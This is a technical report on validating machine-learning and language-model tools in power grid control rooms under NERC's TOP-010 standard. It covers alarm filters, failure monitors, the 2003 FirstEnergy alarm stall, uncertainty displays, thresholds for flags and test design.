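Mai and colleagues offer a guarantee for multiple outages, but it covers only the chance of finding at least one severe combination. Their model generates combinations of outages that are likely to be severe, and full studies then check them. If each generated case has a probability p of being severe, the chance that B independent cases include none is (1 − p)ᴮ. In their tests, about 90 per cent of the cases fell in the high-severity band. At that rate, two studies reduce the chance of finding no severe case to 1 per cent, but they can find at most two severe combinations, and there may be hundreds. The guarantee also fails if the model performs worse under present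 conditions than in the earlier tests used to estimate p.

Classifiers have the most trouble detecting rare dangers. In *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026) used TabPFN to predict whether a 68-bus grid would remain stable after each of 22 faults. Jolotia and Pareek tested the same model for state estimation. With 12,000 training cases per fault, TabPFN caught 96.4 per cent of unstable cases on average, compared with 81 per cent when it had 120.

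For one fault, only 1 per cent of cases were unstable, so a model that labelled every case stable would be right 99 per cent of the time. When a single TabPFN model handled all 22 faults, it caught 58.9 per cent of this fault's unstable cases, missing about 49 of 120 in the test. An earlier method caught 3.1 per cent. Performance was also weaker for faults at locations absent from the training data. With ten examples of the new fault, TabPFN caught 78 per cent of unstable cases. Arowolo and colleagues advise operators to validate the model's output before making a decision.

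Random sampling can provide that validation, using a stability simulation as the reference instead of a power-flow study. Each simulation of the 68-bus grid takes about 0.2 seconds, so 299 would take about a minute. A full-size grid would need much longer.

If a model predicts every voltage, engineers can check every outage with less computation by putting those voltages into the network equations and calculating how far the power at each bus fails to balance. A power-flow problem has as many equations as unknowns, so it does not have the undetectable combinations of voltage errors that missing meters create in state estimation. In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) report an average imbalance below 1 per cent of the average power at a bus on a 118-bus grid. The worst imbalances were often several times that average power, and they leave measuring the frequency of such errors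 to future work. An operator could send every outage with a large imbalance for full study, whatever loading the model predicts.

*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) instead places the neural network inside an iterative calculation, so operators can again check whether the calculation converges. Classifiers that output only "safe" or "dangerous" allow neither check, so operators who use them must rely on sampling.

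## Detecting alarm failure when a model filters the alarms

The display looks normal when a screening tool wrongly skips an outage or when an alarm fails to appear. R4 of TOP-010 addresses one cause of missing alarms, a failure of the alarm processor. A learned filter adds another cause, because it can run normally and still hide an alarm that staff needed to see.

### How a monitor detects a stalled processor

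An alarm processor checks each new batch of telemetry and raises two kinds of alarm. A status alarm means that a device has changed state or is in the wrong state, such as a breaker that has opened. A limit alarm means that a measured value, such as the flow on a line, has crossed a preset limit. On a calm day the processor may raise no alarms for some time, so staff cannot tell from silence alone whether the grid is healthy or the processor has stopped.

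A heartbeat monitor shows whether the alarm processor is still running. The processor sends a short signal at fixed intervals, and a separate program notifies staff when the signals stop. A watchdog is a countdown timer that the processor must keep resetting, and it sends a notice if it reaches zero. If the processor signals every ten seconds and the monitor allows three missed signals, staff would learn of a stall in about half a minute.

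FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had the kind of failure R4 is meant to catch on 14 August 2003. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14, after which the alarm program stalled while processing an event. The Register (2004) reported that a coding error had let two processes write to the same data at once, sending the program into an endless loop. The server running it failed at 14:41. The backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the control room. The rest of the system generally went on collecting valid data, so the operators, seeing no alarms, believed the grid was in order. When a neighbouring utility called at 14:32 about a 345-kilovolt line that had tripped and reclosed, FirstEnergy had no alarm or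 log of it. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed all expected processes running, but the alarms were still frozen. For over an hour, nobody in the control room realised the computers were malfunctioning.

A monitor that checked only whether the alarm program was running would have missed this, since a program in an endless loop is still running. The restart diagnostics had the same weakness. A heartbeat can also miss it if one part of the program sends the signal while another processes the alarms. The part that processes the alarms should therefore send the signal, and only after finishing a batch. The monitor can also track the age of the oldest unprocessed event, which would have risen steadily at FirstEnergy from 14:14 on.

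### How R4 lost the word "independent"

NERC's first draft, from September 2015, numbered the requirement R7 and called for an "independent alarm process monitor". NERC explained in the draft that such a monitor would not fail at the same time as the alarm processor. Several companies still asked what "independent" meant, and some asked whether the monitor had to be separate from the energy management system. NERC replied in December 2015 that the energy management system could host it.

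The second draft dropped "independent", but NERC kept the idea in the accompanying rationale, writing that the monitor "must not fail with a simultaneous failure" of the processor. The draft also added a severity level, so that having a monitor that failed to notify System Operators became a high violation, one step below severe. Having no monitor remained a severe violation.

In the final round of comments, the City and County of San Francisco called the terms in R4 awkward and proposed that operators monitor their "alarm system" instead. NERC declined because it did not think the new wording would clearly ensure that operators had a monitoring capability. Arizona Public Service suggested changes to the guidance, and the final version advises operators to design the monitor so that it does not fail when the alarm processor stalls.

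An operator whose monitor runs inside the energy management system therefore has to consider what the monitor shares with the alarm program. At FirstEnergy, a monitor on the same server as the alarm program would have stopped at 14:41. Operators can test for this by stopping the alarm program, and then the whole server, in a test environment and checking whether the notification still arrives.

The rejected wording would also have made learned filters easier to classify. A filter between the processor and the screen is plainly part of an alarm system. But a utility that bought the filter from a different supplier might argue that it is not part of the "alarm processor", even if it does some of the processor's job.

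### Errors that a heartbeat cannot detect

Suppose a storm produces 412 alarms in ten minutes. A learned filter displays 31 of them individually, combines 321 into a few incidents and suppresses 60 as repeats. One of the 412 reports that the cooling pumps on a large transformer have stopped. The filter combines it with 40 minor communication alarms from the same substation into an incident labeled "communication fault". Nobody knows that the transformer is heating up, even though the software finishes every batch on time and its heartbeat stays regular.

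A language model that summarises alarms can also misdescribe one. After a lightning strike, a line often trips and recloses within seconds. If the line fails to reclose but the summary gives the correct line and time with the outcome "tripped and reclosed", staff will believe that the line is in service.

Switching to a backup does not help with either error if the backup runs the same model on the same alarms. The table compares what three kinds of check can detect.

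| Fault | Heartbeat | Count of alarms in and out | Test alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software stalls | Yes, if the signal depends on finished work | Yes | Yes |
| The filter loses an alarm without a record | No | Yes | Only if a test triggers the same error |
| The filter puts an alarm in the wrong incident | No | No | Only if a test triggers the same error |
| A summary misstates what happened | No | No | Only if a test triggers the same error |

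### Whether a bad filter is a "failure" under R4

TOP-010 does not define "failure". On the narrow reading, an alarm processor fails when it stops producing alarms, so a filter that wrongly hides one alarm in a thousand has not failed, because it is still producing the others. The guidance refers to a "stall", and the monitors it names detect stalls. In its petition to FERC, NERC wrote that operators would receive notifications "during unplanned loss of alarming capabilities". The task force recommendation behind R4 likewise concerned the minimum availability of alarm tools.

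The broad reading relies on other passages in the same petition, where NERC described R4 as providing for awareness "when key alarming tools are not performing as intended". The guidance in the NERC standard also lists alerts when monitoring capabilities "degrade or become unavailable" among the activities that real-time monitoring may include. A filter that hides important alarms is not performing as intended, because its purpose is to show them to staff.

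The narrow reading fits R4 better for a single mistake by the filter. R4 requires a notification when a failure has occurred, and a monitor that could recognise every wrongly hidden alarm would have to be a better filter than the one it was checking. But even the narrow reading can cover a lasting fault that causes a partial loss of alarms, such as a software update that makes the filter hide every alarm from one substation.

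If NERC's enforcement staff treated the second kind of fault as a failure, an operator that relies on a heartbeat alone would have a monitor that did not notify anyone, which is a high-severity violation. R4 also has no quality criteria like those in R1 to R3, so an operator that wants to control the filter's errors has to set its own. The checks below test whether the right alarms reach staff, as well as whether the software is running.

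### Counting alarms in and out

The simplest check is to account for every alarm. Over any interval,

received = displayed + grouped + suppressed + waiting.

In the storm example, 31 + 321 + 60 + 0 = 412, so the count balances. If only 318 alarms had reached an incident, the total would be 409 and three alarms would be missing. This check would also have exposed the FirstEnergy stall, because events kept arriving and no alarms came out.

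The totals can match even when alarms are missing, because a filter that loses three alarms and lists three others twice still outputs 412. The software should therefore give each alarm a unique number before the model receives it, then confirm that every number appears exactly once in the output. Ordinary code outside the model should do this, since a language model can also miscount its own output.

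Reconciliation does not show whether the filter handled an alarm correctly. The cooling alarm is counted even though it is under the wrong heading. Separate totals for each priority level make such errors easier to notice. For instance, a simple rule can flag for review any incident called "communication fault" that contains a high-priority equipment alarm.

For summaries, a stronger safeguard is to limit what the model writes. Ordinary code can copy the device, its new state and the time from the alarm record, while the model decides only how to group and order the alarms. The model then cannot misreport a failed reclosure as successful, although it can still group that alarm with the wrong incident.

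### Alarms that bypass the model

Some alarms are too important to depend on a model. Fixed rules can send them directly to the System Operator before the filter processes them. A utility might include the loss of any line above a certain voltage, a breaker that failed to open, a flow above an emergency rating and abnormal frequency. The notification that R4 requires also belongs in this group, because the filter could otherwise hide it like any other alarm, and the operator might not learn that the alarm processor has failed.

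The list of alarms that bypass the model has to stay short to be useful. If it covers 5 per cent of the 412 alarms in the storm, staff receive about 21 directly, which they can probably read. If it covers half, they receive 206, which is too many. A bypass rule can also use only what the alarm record contains, so it will miss two minor alarms that together reveal a serious problem, or an important alarm that someone gave the wrong priority.

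Staff should also be able to open the full, unfiltered list at any time, so that they can check a doubtful summary and continue working if they switch the model off. But the list is a weak way to discover a missing alarm, because someone who does not know that an alarm is missing has little reason to search for it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force similarly reported that, without alarms, operators would have had to scan many data points on separate displays and would have had difficulty finding the most relevant screens quickly.

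A regular review makes better use of the list. Suppose an engineer checks a random sample of 60 alarms that the filter grouped or suppressed last week and finds two, or 3.3 per cent, that it should have displayed. At that rate, about 13 of the 381 alarms that the filter did not display individually during the storm would have belonged on the screen. Unlike test alarms, the review shows how the filter handled real alarms, but it finds errors only afterwards. It is also unlikely to find very rare errors. If one hidden alarm in 10,000 is critical, a sample of 60 has only a 0.6 per cent chance of including one.

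### Test alarms with known right handling

Engineers can use test alarms to measure directly how often the filter misses something important. They write a set of alarms, record how the filter should handle each one, then insert them into the incoming stream and compare the results with what they recorded. Each expected result should be specific enough for software to check automatically, such as "display individually within ten seconds at high priority" rather than "handle sensibly".

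Test alarms must not mislead the control room. One solution is to run a second copy of the filter on the live alarms mixed with test alarms, and to keep its output off the operators' screens. The copy must use the same model version and settings as the live filter. This setup does not test whether alarms reach the screens, so the live system needs its own test. An alarm from a dummy device, switched on and off every few minutes, can show that a message still travels from the input to the display.

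Suppose the filter handles 60 test alarms without a miss. By the binomial limit used for contingency screens, the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049, or 4.9 per cent.

A control room that receives 200 important alarms a year could therefore still miss nearly ten of them. With one miss in the 60 tests, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to 7.7 per cent. The filter would have to handle 2,995 tests without a miss to support a limit of 0.1 per cent.

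Engineers cannot reach that number by running the same 60 tests 50 times. A model that always gives the same output for the same input will produce the same 60 results each time, so the repeats add no information about other alarms. Some language models vary their answers to the same input. Repeating the tests measures that variation but still covers only 60 situations. The count should start again when the supplier changes the model, because the earlier results came from the old version.

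A small set of tests is much better at detecting a sudden deterioration. If an update makes the filter miss 10 per cent of important alarms, 60 varied tests have a 99.8 per cent chance of including at least one miss. They are less likely to detect a local fault. In a network of 200 substations, 60 tests at different substations have only a 30 per cent chance of including the one whose alarms the filter now hides. Engineers can cover all 200 in four days by testing different substations each day.

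### Why test alarms may not resemble real ones

The limit of 4.9 per cent applies only to alarms like those in the test. Engineers write tests for problems they have seen or can imagine, but a filter may miss an alarm caused by a combination of conditions that nobody thought of.

Test alarms also tend to arrive one at a time, whereas many real alarms arrive in a flood. Suppose a filter misses 0.5 per cent of isolated alarms and 20 per cent of those that arrive among hundreds of others. It has a 74 per cent chance of passing 60 isolated tests without a miss, but those tests would not measure its performance in a flood. Engineers should therefore insert some of the tests into recordings of past disturbances. If 30 of the 60 tests are inserted this way and the filter passes them all, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate in floods is 9.5 per cent.

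Test alarms also differ from real ones in the surrounding data. When a real line trips, its flow falls to zero and the flows on nearby lines change, but an inserted alarm leaves all the measurements as they were. A filter that compares alarms with telemetry may therefore correctly hide the test alarm as false. The model could also make the opposite error and show test alarms because it has learned to recognise their device names or regular timing. Engineers can avoid both problems by simulating the measurements along with the alarm, using realistic names in the second copy of the filter and varying the timing. They should also keep the tests secret from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the model to pass them.

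### Alarm assistants in 2026

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) built an alarm assistant called aLLarMa and demonstrated it in March 2026 in the *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). Users ask questions in plain English about live or archived alarms, and the application returns a network diagram, a table of results and an explanation written by a language model. It can find voltage alarms or "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly, and a 2026 update added basic suggested actions. The online demonstration covers a single substation. *Al Lar Ma* (Kelly, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes the application as decision support and lists knowledge graphs, which store items and the connections between them, among its subjects.

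EPRI says that operational data are "securely segregated" from the language model and that "by-design guardrails eliminate hallucinations", meaning statements that the model makes up. The application can run on a utility's own server or laptop with no internet connection. The presentation gives no measured accuracy or test results to support the claim about hallucinations, so a utility should treat it as a design goal until it has run its own tests.

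The table can be incomplete even if every row comes straight from the database. Suppose an operator asks for all active voltage alarms, and the model turns the request into a search of only the 345-kilovolt network. The table then lists four alarms and omits seven on the 138-kilovolt network, so staff may conclude that the problem is smaller than it is. The display should therefore show the search conditions next to the results, along with the total number of active alarms.

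EPRI also promotes aLLarMa as a way to "identify and prioritize critical alarms". If a utility used that ranking to decide which alarms appear on the main screen, the application would be doing more than advising and would need the checks described above.

Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented SEA-IT, an alarm tool from a US national laboratory that runs an AI model on the user's own premises. A separate project, in EPRI's *Control Room of the Future*, trained a machine-learning model on alarm data, using labels from an operator and labels generated automatically from time windows. Automatic labels take little effort to produce, but alarms from two unrelated faults in the same window can get the same label, and a model trained on them may learn to merge separate incidents. The project also charted the model's accuracy during training, but this measures how well the model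 fits its examples and is a poor guide to how it will handle a new disturbance.

A utility needs the supplier to report the share of important alarms that the filter missed, the number of important alarms in the test, and separate results for alarm floods. Overall accuracy is the wrong figure to ask for, as it is with contingency classifiers, because the important cases are rare.

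## Setting thresholds, showing the indicator and acting on it

Most of the indicators in the earlier sections are continuous scores, such as a squared distance of 45 or a spread of 15 megawatts. A System Operator cannot tell from such a number alone whether to rely on a result. A procedure under R3 therefore needs to sort the scores into a few states and specify what staff should do in each.

Three states are usually enough for the indicator. Staff rely on a usable result as normal, confirm a suspect result before acting on it, and assess the grid by other means when a result is not usable.

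### Turning a score into a state

Engineers can set the limits from archived cases where they know the true answer. They run the tool on each case, group the cases by score and measure the errors in each group. Suppose 10,000 archived cases for one line give these results.

| Score | Cases | Error exceeded in 5% of cases | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 9,700 | 30 MW | Usable |
| 2 to 4 | 250 | 90 MW | Suspect |
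| Above 4 | 50 | 260 MW | Not usable |

The line's limit is 750 megawatts. If the tool estimates the flow at 610, an error of 30 or 90 still leaves the line within its limit, but an error of 260 could hide an overload. If the estimate is 735, even an error of 30 could hide one. Fixed thresholds on the score are therefore too crude for heavily loaded lines, and comparing the likely error with the remaining margin is better. The figure of 260 is rough, because only two or three of the 50 cases lie beyond it.

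A score that hovers around 2 would switch the display between usable and suspect every few minutes. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the score to fall further, say to 1.5, before the result counts as usable again. If the check itself fails and produces no score, the software should treat the result as suspect at best, because otherwise it will look like a good result.

NERC's 2019 guidance on R3 suggests using past values and engineering judgement to set the limits that TOP-010 leaves to each operator. The engineers who know the network should propose the limits, but System Operators should agree to them, because the System Operators will have to stop and check whenever a flag appears. The tool's supplier can explain the score and provide test results, but it should not choose the limits, since it does not know how close each line runs to its rating and has a commercial reason to prefer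 fewer flags.

The guidance's example of warnings at two and three standard deviations can produce more false warnings than expected when scores are not normally distributed. With 288 runs a day, a normally distributed score will be more than two standard deviations above its average about 6.6 times a day, and more than three about 0.4 times. But J, a state estimator's weighted sum of squared residuals, has a longer upper tail. With two degrees of freedom, its average and standard deviation are both 2, so the three-standard-deviation threshold is 8. J exceeds 8 in 1.8 per cent of sound runs, which would give about five severe warnings a day from a healthy estimator. Engineers can instead set the threshold at a percentile of past scores. The 99.9th percentile gives about two warnings a week whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as conditions stay similar.

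NERC also suggests showing the status of all the tools on a "traffic light" display. If the light follows a combined index, the average can hide one bad factor. For example, if five equally weighted factors are scored from 0 to 100, and four score 100 and one scores 0, the index is 80, which may well show as green. It is safer to give the light the colour of the worst factor.

### Why most flags are false

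Suppose a learned tool runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and gives a materially wrong result once in 1,000 runs. A check flags 90 per cent of the wrong results and 1 per cent of the sound ones. On an average day,

wrong results flagged = 288 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.26

sound results flagged = 288 × 0.999 × 0.01 = 2.88.

Staff see about 3.14 flags a day, of which only 0.26, or 8 per cent, are real. The check is quite good, but wrong results are so rare that flagging even 1 per cent of the sound results produces more false flags than real ones. After a few weeks, many people will stop investigating the flags.

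The table shows the effect of adding a second check with the same 90 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-flag rate. The tool gives about 105 wrong results a year.

| Rule | Flags per day | Share that are real | Wrong results missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 3.1 | 8% | 11 |
| Flag if either of two independent checks objects | 6.0 | 5% | 1 |
| Flag only if both object, independent checks | 0.26 | 89% | 20 |
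| Flag only if both object, and the second repeats half of the first's false flags | 1.7 | 14% | 20 |

Flagging a result only when it fails both checks makes the flags far more credible but nearly doubles the misses. Because the indicator has three states, an operator doesn't have to choose a single rule. It can mark results that fail one check as suspect and results that fail both as not usable.

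The right rule also depends on what staff do next. If 8 per cent of flags are real, acting on a flag is justified when missing a wrong result does more than about 11 times as much harm as acting needlessly. An automatic comparison with a conventional program easily meets that condition, but moving the whole control room to a backup assessment may not. If 89 per cent of flags are real, acting is justified even when a needless action does eight times as much harm as a miss.

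The last row of the table is probably closer to practice than the row above it. Readings on a public holiday can be correct but unfamiliar, and two detectors that both look at the inputs will raise the same false flag. Two checks on the same data can also miss the same error, such as a breaker shown in the wrong position. A detector of unfamiliar inputs and a comparison with a meter the tool did not use are more likely to err independently.

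These percentages also change with conditions. In a storm, one result in 20 might be wrong. If the check still flagged only 1 per cent of sound results, 83 per cent of its flags would be correct. But a storm also makes the inputs unusual, which could raise the false-flag rate. If that rate rose to 10 per cent, only 32 per cent of flags would be correct. Engineers should measure the rates separately for disturbed conditions, when staff most need to know how likely a flag is to be correct.

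The guidance recommends periodically reviewing the factors and the method to reduce false positives while still catching every legitimate problem. Fewer false positives usually mean more missed problems, unless the check itself improves. A review that counts only false positives will steadily raise the limits, so it should also count the wrong results that the check let through.

### Who has to see the indicator

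R1 and R2 require operators to indicate data quality "to the System Operator", while R3 does not specify a recipient. NERC includes support staff among the operating personnel who may see the indicator. R1 and R2 of IRO-018, which applies to Reliability Coordinators, differ in the same way.

The omission was deliberate. NERC explains in its 2019 guidance that people other than System Operators sometimes monitor the results, and that each organisation may decide who needs to see them. Alarms, e-mails and automated messages to the people expected to respond are acceptable. A utility could therefore comply with R3 by e-mailing every flag on its learned state estimator to an engineer.

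Emailing only support staff is not enough if nobody reads the inbox at night, because the same guidance expects operators to monitor the quality of their Real-time Assessments around the clock. A pager only partly solves this problem, because the person paged may not tell the control room, as happened at FirstEnergy in 2003. If a utility notifies only support staff, its procedure should state who must then call the System Operator and how soon.

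The difference in wording also complicates how to display a learned flow estimate that falls under both R1 and R3. The System Operator must see the estimate's quality when it replaces a meter reading, but not necessarily when it feeds contingency analysis. Keeping two displays for the same number can lead to mistakes, so it is simplest to show the System Operator the estimate's quality in both cases.

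### Whether to show model uncertainty at the desk

System Operators need to see the indicator mainly because they have to act on the result. Without any sign of uncertainty, an estimate of 610 megawatts looks as reliable as a meter reading. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001) also gives System Operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of assessment tools, and they can judge these requests better if they have seen how the tool has been performing.

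However, every extra signal takes attention from the grid, and most flags are false. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), a paper on a 2021 competition for AI assistants, describes a test in which the assistant had to warn the human operator early enough to respond, taking the operator's mental workload into account. A System Operator may also be unable to check a stated uncertainty, and then takes the blame for a judgement that belongs to the engineers who approved the tool.

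People in the industry are divided on whether they can recognise a bad answer. In NERC's 2024 survey on machine learning, 53 per cent agreed or strongly agreed with an item on knowing when a tool gives a bad answer, and 47 per cent disagreed or strongly disagreed. If the item drew about 40 responses, as the questions on individual uses did, the margin of error is around 15 percentage points. The answers measure how confident people feel, and someone who has never noticed a silent error may feel very confident.

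Experiments outside the power industry suggest that such confidence is risky. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made significantly more errors than people who worked without it. In these cases, tutors who saw only the AI's label, with no explanation, were wrong 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the public, so expertise helped too little to be relied on.

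Showing the AI's confidence can help people judge when to follow its suggestions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants made decisions first with plain AI suggestions and then with an added feature. Those shown the AI's confidence followed correct suggestions more often and wrong ones less often, while written explanations made little difference. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of industrial decision support, cites earlier work that links over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. A single well-tested number may therefore be a better safeguard than a paragraph of reasoning from a language model.

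But displaying confidence only helps if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the earlier example of the town with two supply lines, where several models could give the same wrong flow, a display of "60 ± 2" would make staff trust the wrong answer more. An operator should display a range only if measurements show that it contains the true value as often as claimed, even in unusual conditions.

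There is much less evidence from control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found that participants who trusted the AI more also reacted faster. Those who thought its benefits outweighed the extra workload accepted more of its suggestions and silenced more alarms. These are correlations, and reacting faster is worse when the suggestion is wrong. For the grid, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes how to measure trust and workload when a neural network assists with contingency analysis, but its findings come from one pilot participant.

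More evidence may come as these tools spread. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) called AI decision support in transmission control rooms "still in its infancy". It named GridOptions, which offers staff several plans for relieving congestion, as one of the first such tools in use.

For now, the best compromise is to express the uncertainty in terms of the decision the System Operator faces. The display could show the flow as 610 megawatts, possibly as high as 700, against a limit of 750, with the word "suspect" and the next step. Support staff can see the raw score and its history. No experiment has tested this exact design on System Operators, so a utility should try it in its training simulator first and count how often people act correctly on real and false flags.

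### Acting before the next assessment is due

The 30-minute limit on Real-time Assessments keeps running while staff investigate a flag. If the last trusted assessment finished at 14:00, the tool's next result is flagged at 14:05, and a backup study takes 12 minutes, staff have until 14:18 to start the study.

| Action | Start | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Check the inputs | 14:05 | The inputs are sound, or staff cannot correct them quickly |
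| Compare with a conventional result | 14:08 | The results disagree, or no conventional result is available |
| Switch to the fallback assessment | 14:12, or 14:15 at the latest | – |
| Inform the Reliability Coordinator | 14:12, in parallel | – |
| Withdraw the learned tool | As soon as staff confirm the error | – |

Staff can find the latest start time for the fallback by counting back from when the next assessment is due. If it is due by 14:30, the study takes 12 minutes and staff allow a three-minute margin, they need to start by 14:15. FERC and ERO Enterprise gave 10 and 15 minutes as examples of when to start an alternative assessment. That count should run from the last sound assessment, not from the flag. If a flag appears at 14:10 and staff allow 15 minutes from then, they start at 14:25 and finish at 14:37, seven minutes late.

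The first step is to check the inputs, because software can list frozen readings, filled gaps and unexpected switch positions within seconds, and the remedy may be simple. If a bad reading explains the flag, staff can substitute a good value and run the tool again.

The conventional result may come from a state estimator, a full power-flow study or a single working meter on the line. While two results disagree, staff should act on the one that indicates the greater danger. TOP-001 already requires this when the disagreement is about a System Operating Limit, the boundary within which staff must keep the grid. If a learned tool puts the limit on a group of lines at 1,200 megawatts and an offline study puts it at 1,050, staff must operate to 1,050. The same caution makes sense for flows, so staff should not dismiss an overload reported by a flagged tool until another source shows that the line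 is within its limit.

NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017) gives endorsed examples of fallbacks for when telemetry is available but the assessment tools are "not solving". A Transmission Operator can rely on its Reliability Coordinator's tools if those tools represent its system accurately. It can monitor present conditions through telemetry and alarms, and run offline studies from the available data to assess possible equipment losses. If little has changed, it may also use earlier results, but it must define in advance how long they remain valid and what counts as a significant change.

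A learned tool seldom stops solving, so the operator's procedure needs to treat "not usable" the same as "not solving". Otherwise, the fallback plan may never be triggered. Earlier results from the flagged tool may contain the same error, so staff should use raw telemetry instead of the tool's own estimates to judge whether conditions have changed.

The Reliability Coordinator's tools are a good fallback only if someone has checked them beforehand. FERC and ERO Enterprise advised operators to ask whether the Reliability Coordinator has their entire network model, whether it runs all their contingencies, and what happens if the data link fails. They also recommended defining roles and practising the switch to the Reliability Coordinator's tools. Operators with learned tools could also ask whether the Reliability Coordinator uses the same supplier's model, because its result might then be wrong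 in the same way as their own.

Other tools need different fallbacks. If a contingency screen fails, the utility can study every outage on the list. If that takes 25 minutes, as in the earlier example with one processor, the utility has to start within five minutes of the last sound assessment. If an alarm filter fails, staff can switch it off and return to the full alarm list immediately. A day-ahead forecast has no 30-minute deadline, but its practical deadline is the last moment when a slow power station can still start in time.

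Under TOP-001, operators must notify the Reliability Coordinator, and other interconnected organisations they know to be affected, of an unplanned outage of assessment capabilities only if it lasts 30 minutes or more. Waiting that long would be a mistake, because if the tool failed just after a sound assessment, the notification would go out as the next one fell due, too late to ask for help with it. The rule also may not apply to a tool that is running but wrong, or to one that a conventional program has replaced. Calling early takes little effort and avoids having to decide whether the rule applies.

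When the tool is withdrawn, the software must grey out its display and also stop its output from reaching other programs, such as contingency analysis that starts from a learned estimator's solution or an alarm processor that compares the estimated flows with limits. One confirmed silent error with serious consequences is enough reason to withdraw a tool, and so is a sudden rise in flags. With an average of 3.1 flags a day, ten or more in one day would happen by chance about once in two years if the flags were independent. Flags tend to cluster, so such days will happen more often than that, but they should still be investigated.

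If staff take the tool offline for planned retraining, the System Operator must have the authority to approve that work. The 30-minute threshold doesn't apply to planned outages. NERC requires notice of any planned outage that removes an assessment capability, even if it lasts only ten minutes.

### When no data supplier is at fault

If a neighbouring utility's meter is stuck, R1 directs staff to contact the company that supplies the reading. R3 doesn't specify anyone to contact, so the operator has to handle the problem itself when a learned tool produces a wrong answer from accurate readings.

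The actions that NERC suggests for R3 are of limited help when the problem is in a neural network's weights, which staff cannot correct during a shift. They include asking field staff to correct faulty readings, entering known good values by hand, using backup data, checking the model information and notifying support staff. Most of these are meant for errors in the data or the network model, which staff can correct in that time. Staff should not adjust accurate inputs until the output looks reasonable, because that would spoil the data for every other program.

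When the tool gives a wrong answer, staff can run its previous version on the same inputs. If the old version gives the right answer, the latest update probably caused the error, and staff can return to the old version. If both versions are wrong in the same way, conditions have probably moved outside the training data, and restoring the old version will not help. The operator can then block the tool only in those conditions, such as when two particular lines are out of service together, or withdraw it completely.

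Each learned tool therefore needs a named owner who can make that decision at any hour. The supplier contract should cover urgent support and access to earlier versions, but staff should be able to stop using a result without waiting for the supplier. NERC changed "resolve" to "address" in R3 as well as in R1, so the operator has to keep a bad result from affecting the next assessment but can repair the model over the following days or weeks.

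## Testing the indicator and keeping evidence for an audit

After setting its thresholds, an operator still has to measure what share of wrong results the indicator misses and what share of sound results it flags. Engineers can measure these rates only on results for which they know the correct answer. TOP-010 does not require this test, so an operator can have complete audit records for an indicator that detects no errors.

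### Replaying disturbances and planting faults

In a replay, engineers feed the telemetry from a past disturbance through the tool and its indicator as if it were arriving live. The correct answers come from the later investigation, which established which breakers had opened and which meters were wrong. The replay should use the readings as they first arrived, because an archive may contain corrected values and filled gaps that will make the tool look better than it would have on the day.

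The test cases must also be new to the tool and to the people who set the thresholds. If engineers split an archive at random, the snapshot from 14:05 may go into the training data and the nearly identical one from 14:10 into the test set. Splitting by whole days or whole disturbances avoids this. Engineers should also count each disturbance once. A three-hour outage produces 36 results at five-minute intervals, but an indicator that catches all 36 has been tested on only one event.

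Most utilities have few recorded disturbances, so engineers also need to plant data faults in ordinary archived cases. They can freeze a reading, reverse its sign or report an open breaker as closed. The original case supplies the correct answer. Suppose they plant 200 faults and treat an error of more than 50 megawatts in any estimated flow as material.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
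| Output materially wrong | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Output still sound | 30 | 90 | 120 |

The indicator missed 12 of the 80 wrong results (15 per cent) and flagged 30 of the 120 sound ones (25 per cent). If a supplier reported only that it "detected 98 of 200 faults", engineers could not work out either rate. The 25 per cent applies only to damaged inputs, so engineers also need to run unaltered cases to find the false-flag rate on an ordinary day.

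To find errors that a tool makes on accurate readings, engineers have to change the simulated network itself, solve its equations and give the tool the resulting readings. Planted data faults, such as frozen meters, cannot reveal these errors. In the earlier example of the town with two supply lines, adding the factory's new demand would show that the residual check misses the tool's error.

### Running the tool in parallel

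In a parallel run, the tool works on live data, but no person or other program acts on its output. The run tests the indicator under real delays and switching, and shows how many flags staff would face on each shift.

The tool in the earlier example of false flags is wrong once in 1,000 runs. Over 30 days it produces 8,640 results, of which about nine are wrong, and the indicator raises about 94 flags. Checking the flags shows how many are false, but any error the indicator missed is among the other 8,546 results. If it missed one, a random sample of 300 of those results has only a 3.5 per cent chance of including it. Software should therefore compare every result with a conventional program where possible, and engineers should investigate the disagreements whether or not the indicator raised a flag.

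A month in which the indicator catches all nine wrong results is still weak evidence, because the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate is 28 per cent by the binomial method used for contingency screens. The evidence is weaker still if the errors share a single cause. A parallel run in May also provides little evidence of how the indicator would perform in a January freeze, so the operator has to rely on replays for the seasons the run doesn't cover.

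### Texas RE's 21 at-risk buses

A teaching example from Texas RE shows how little a small test can establish. Dziho trained a classifier to predict which buses in a 180-bus distribution network had poor voltage, using each bus's position in the network and local demand and generation. In a test on 45 buses, the classifier missed five of the 21 at-risk buses and raised false alarms on two of the 24 normal ones.

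The detection rate is 16/21, or 76 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval from about 53 to 92 per cent. The classifier might therefore miss anywhere from one in 12 at-risk buses to nearly half of them. The false-alarm rate of 8 per cent is also uncertain, with an interval from 1 to 27 per cent. The test would need around 280 at-risk buses to estimate the detection rate to within about 5 percentage points.

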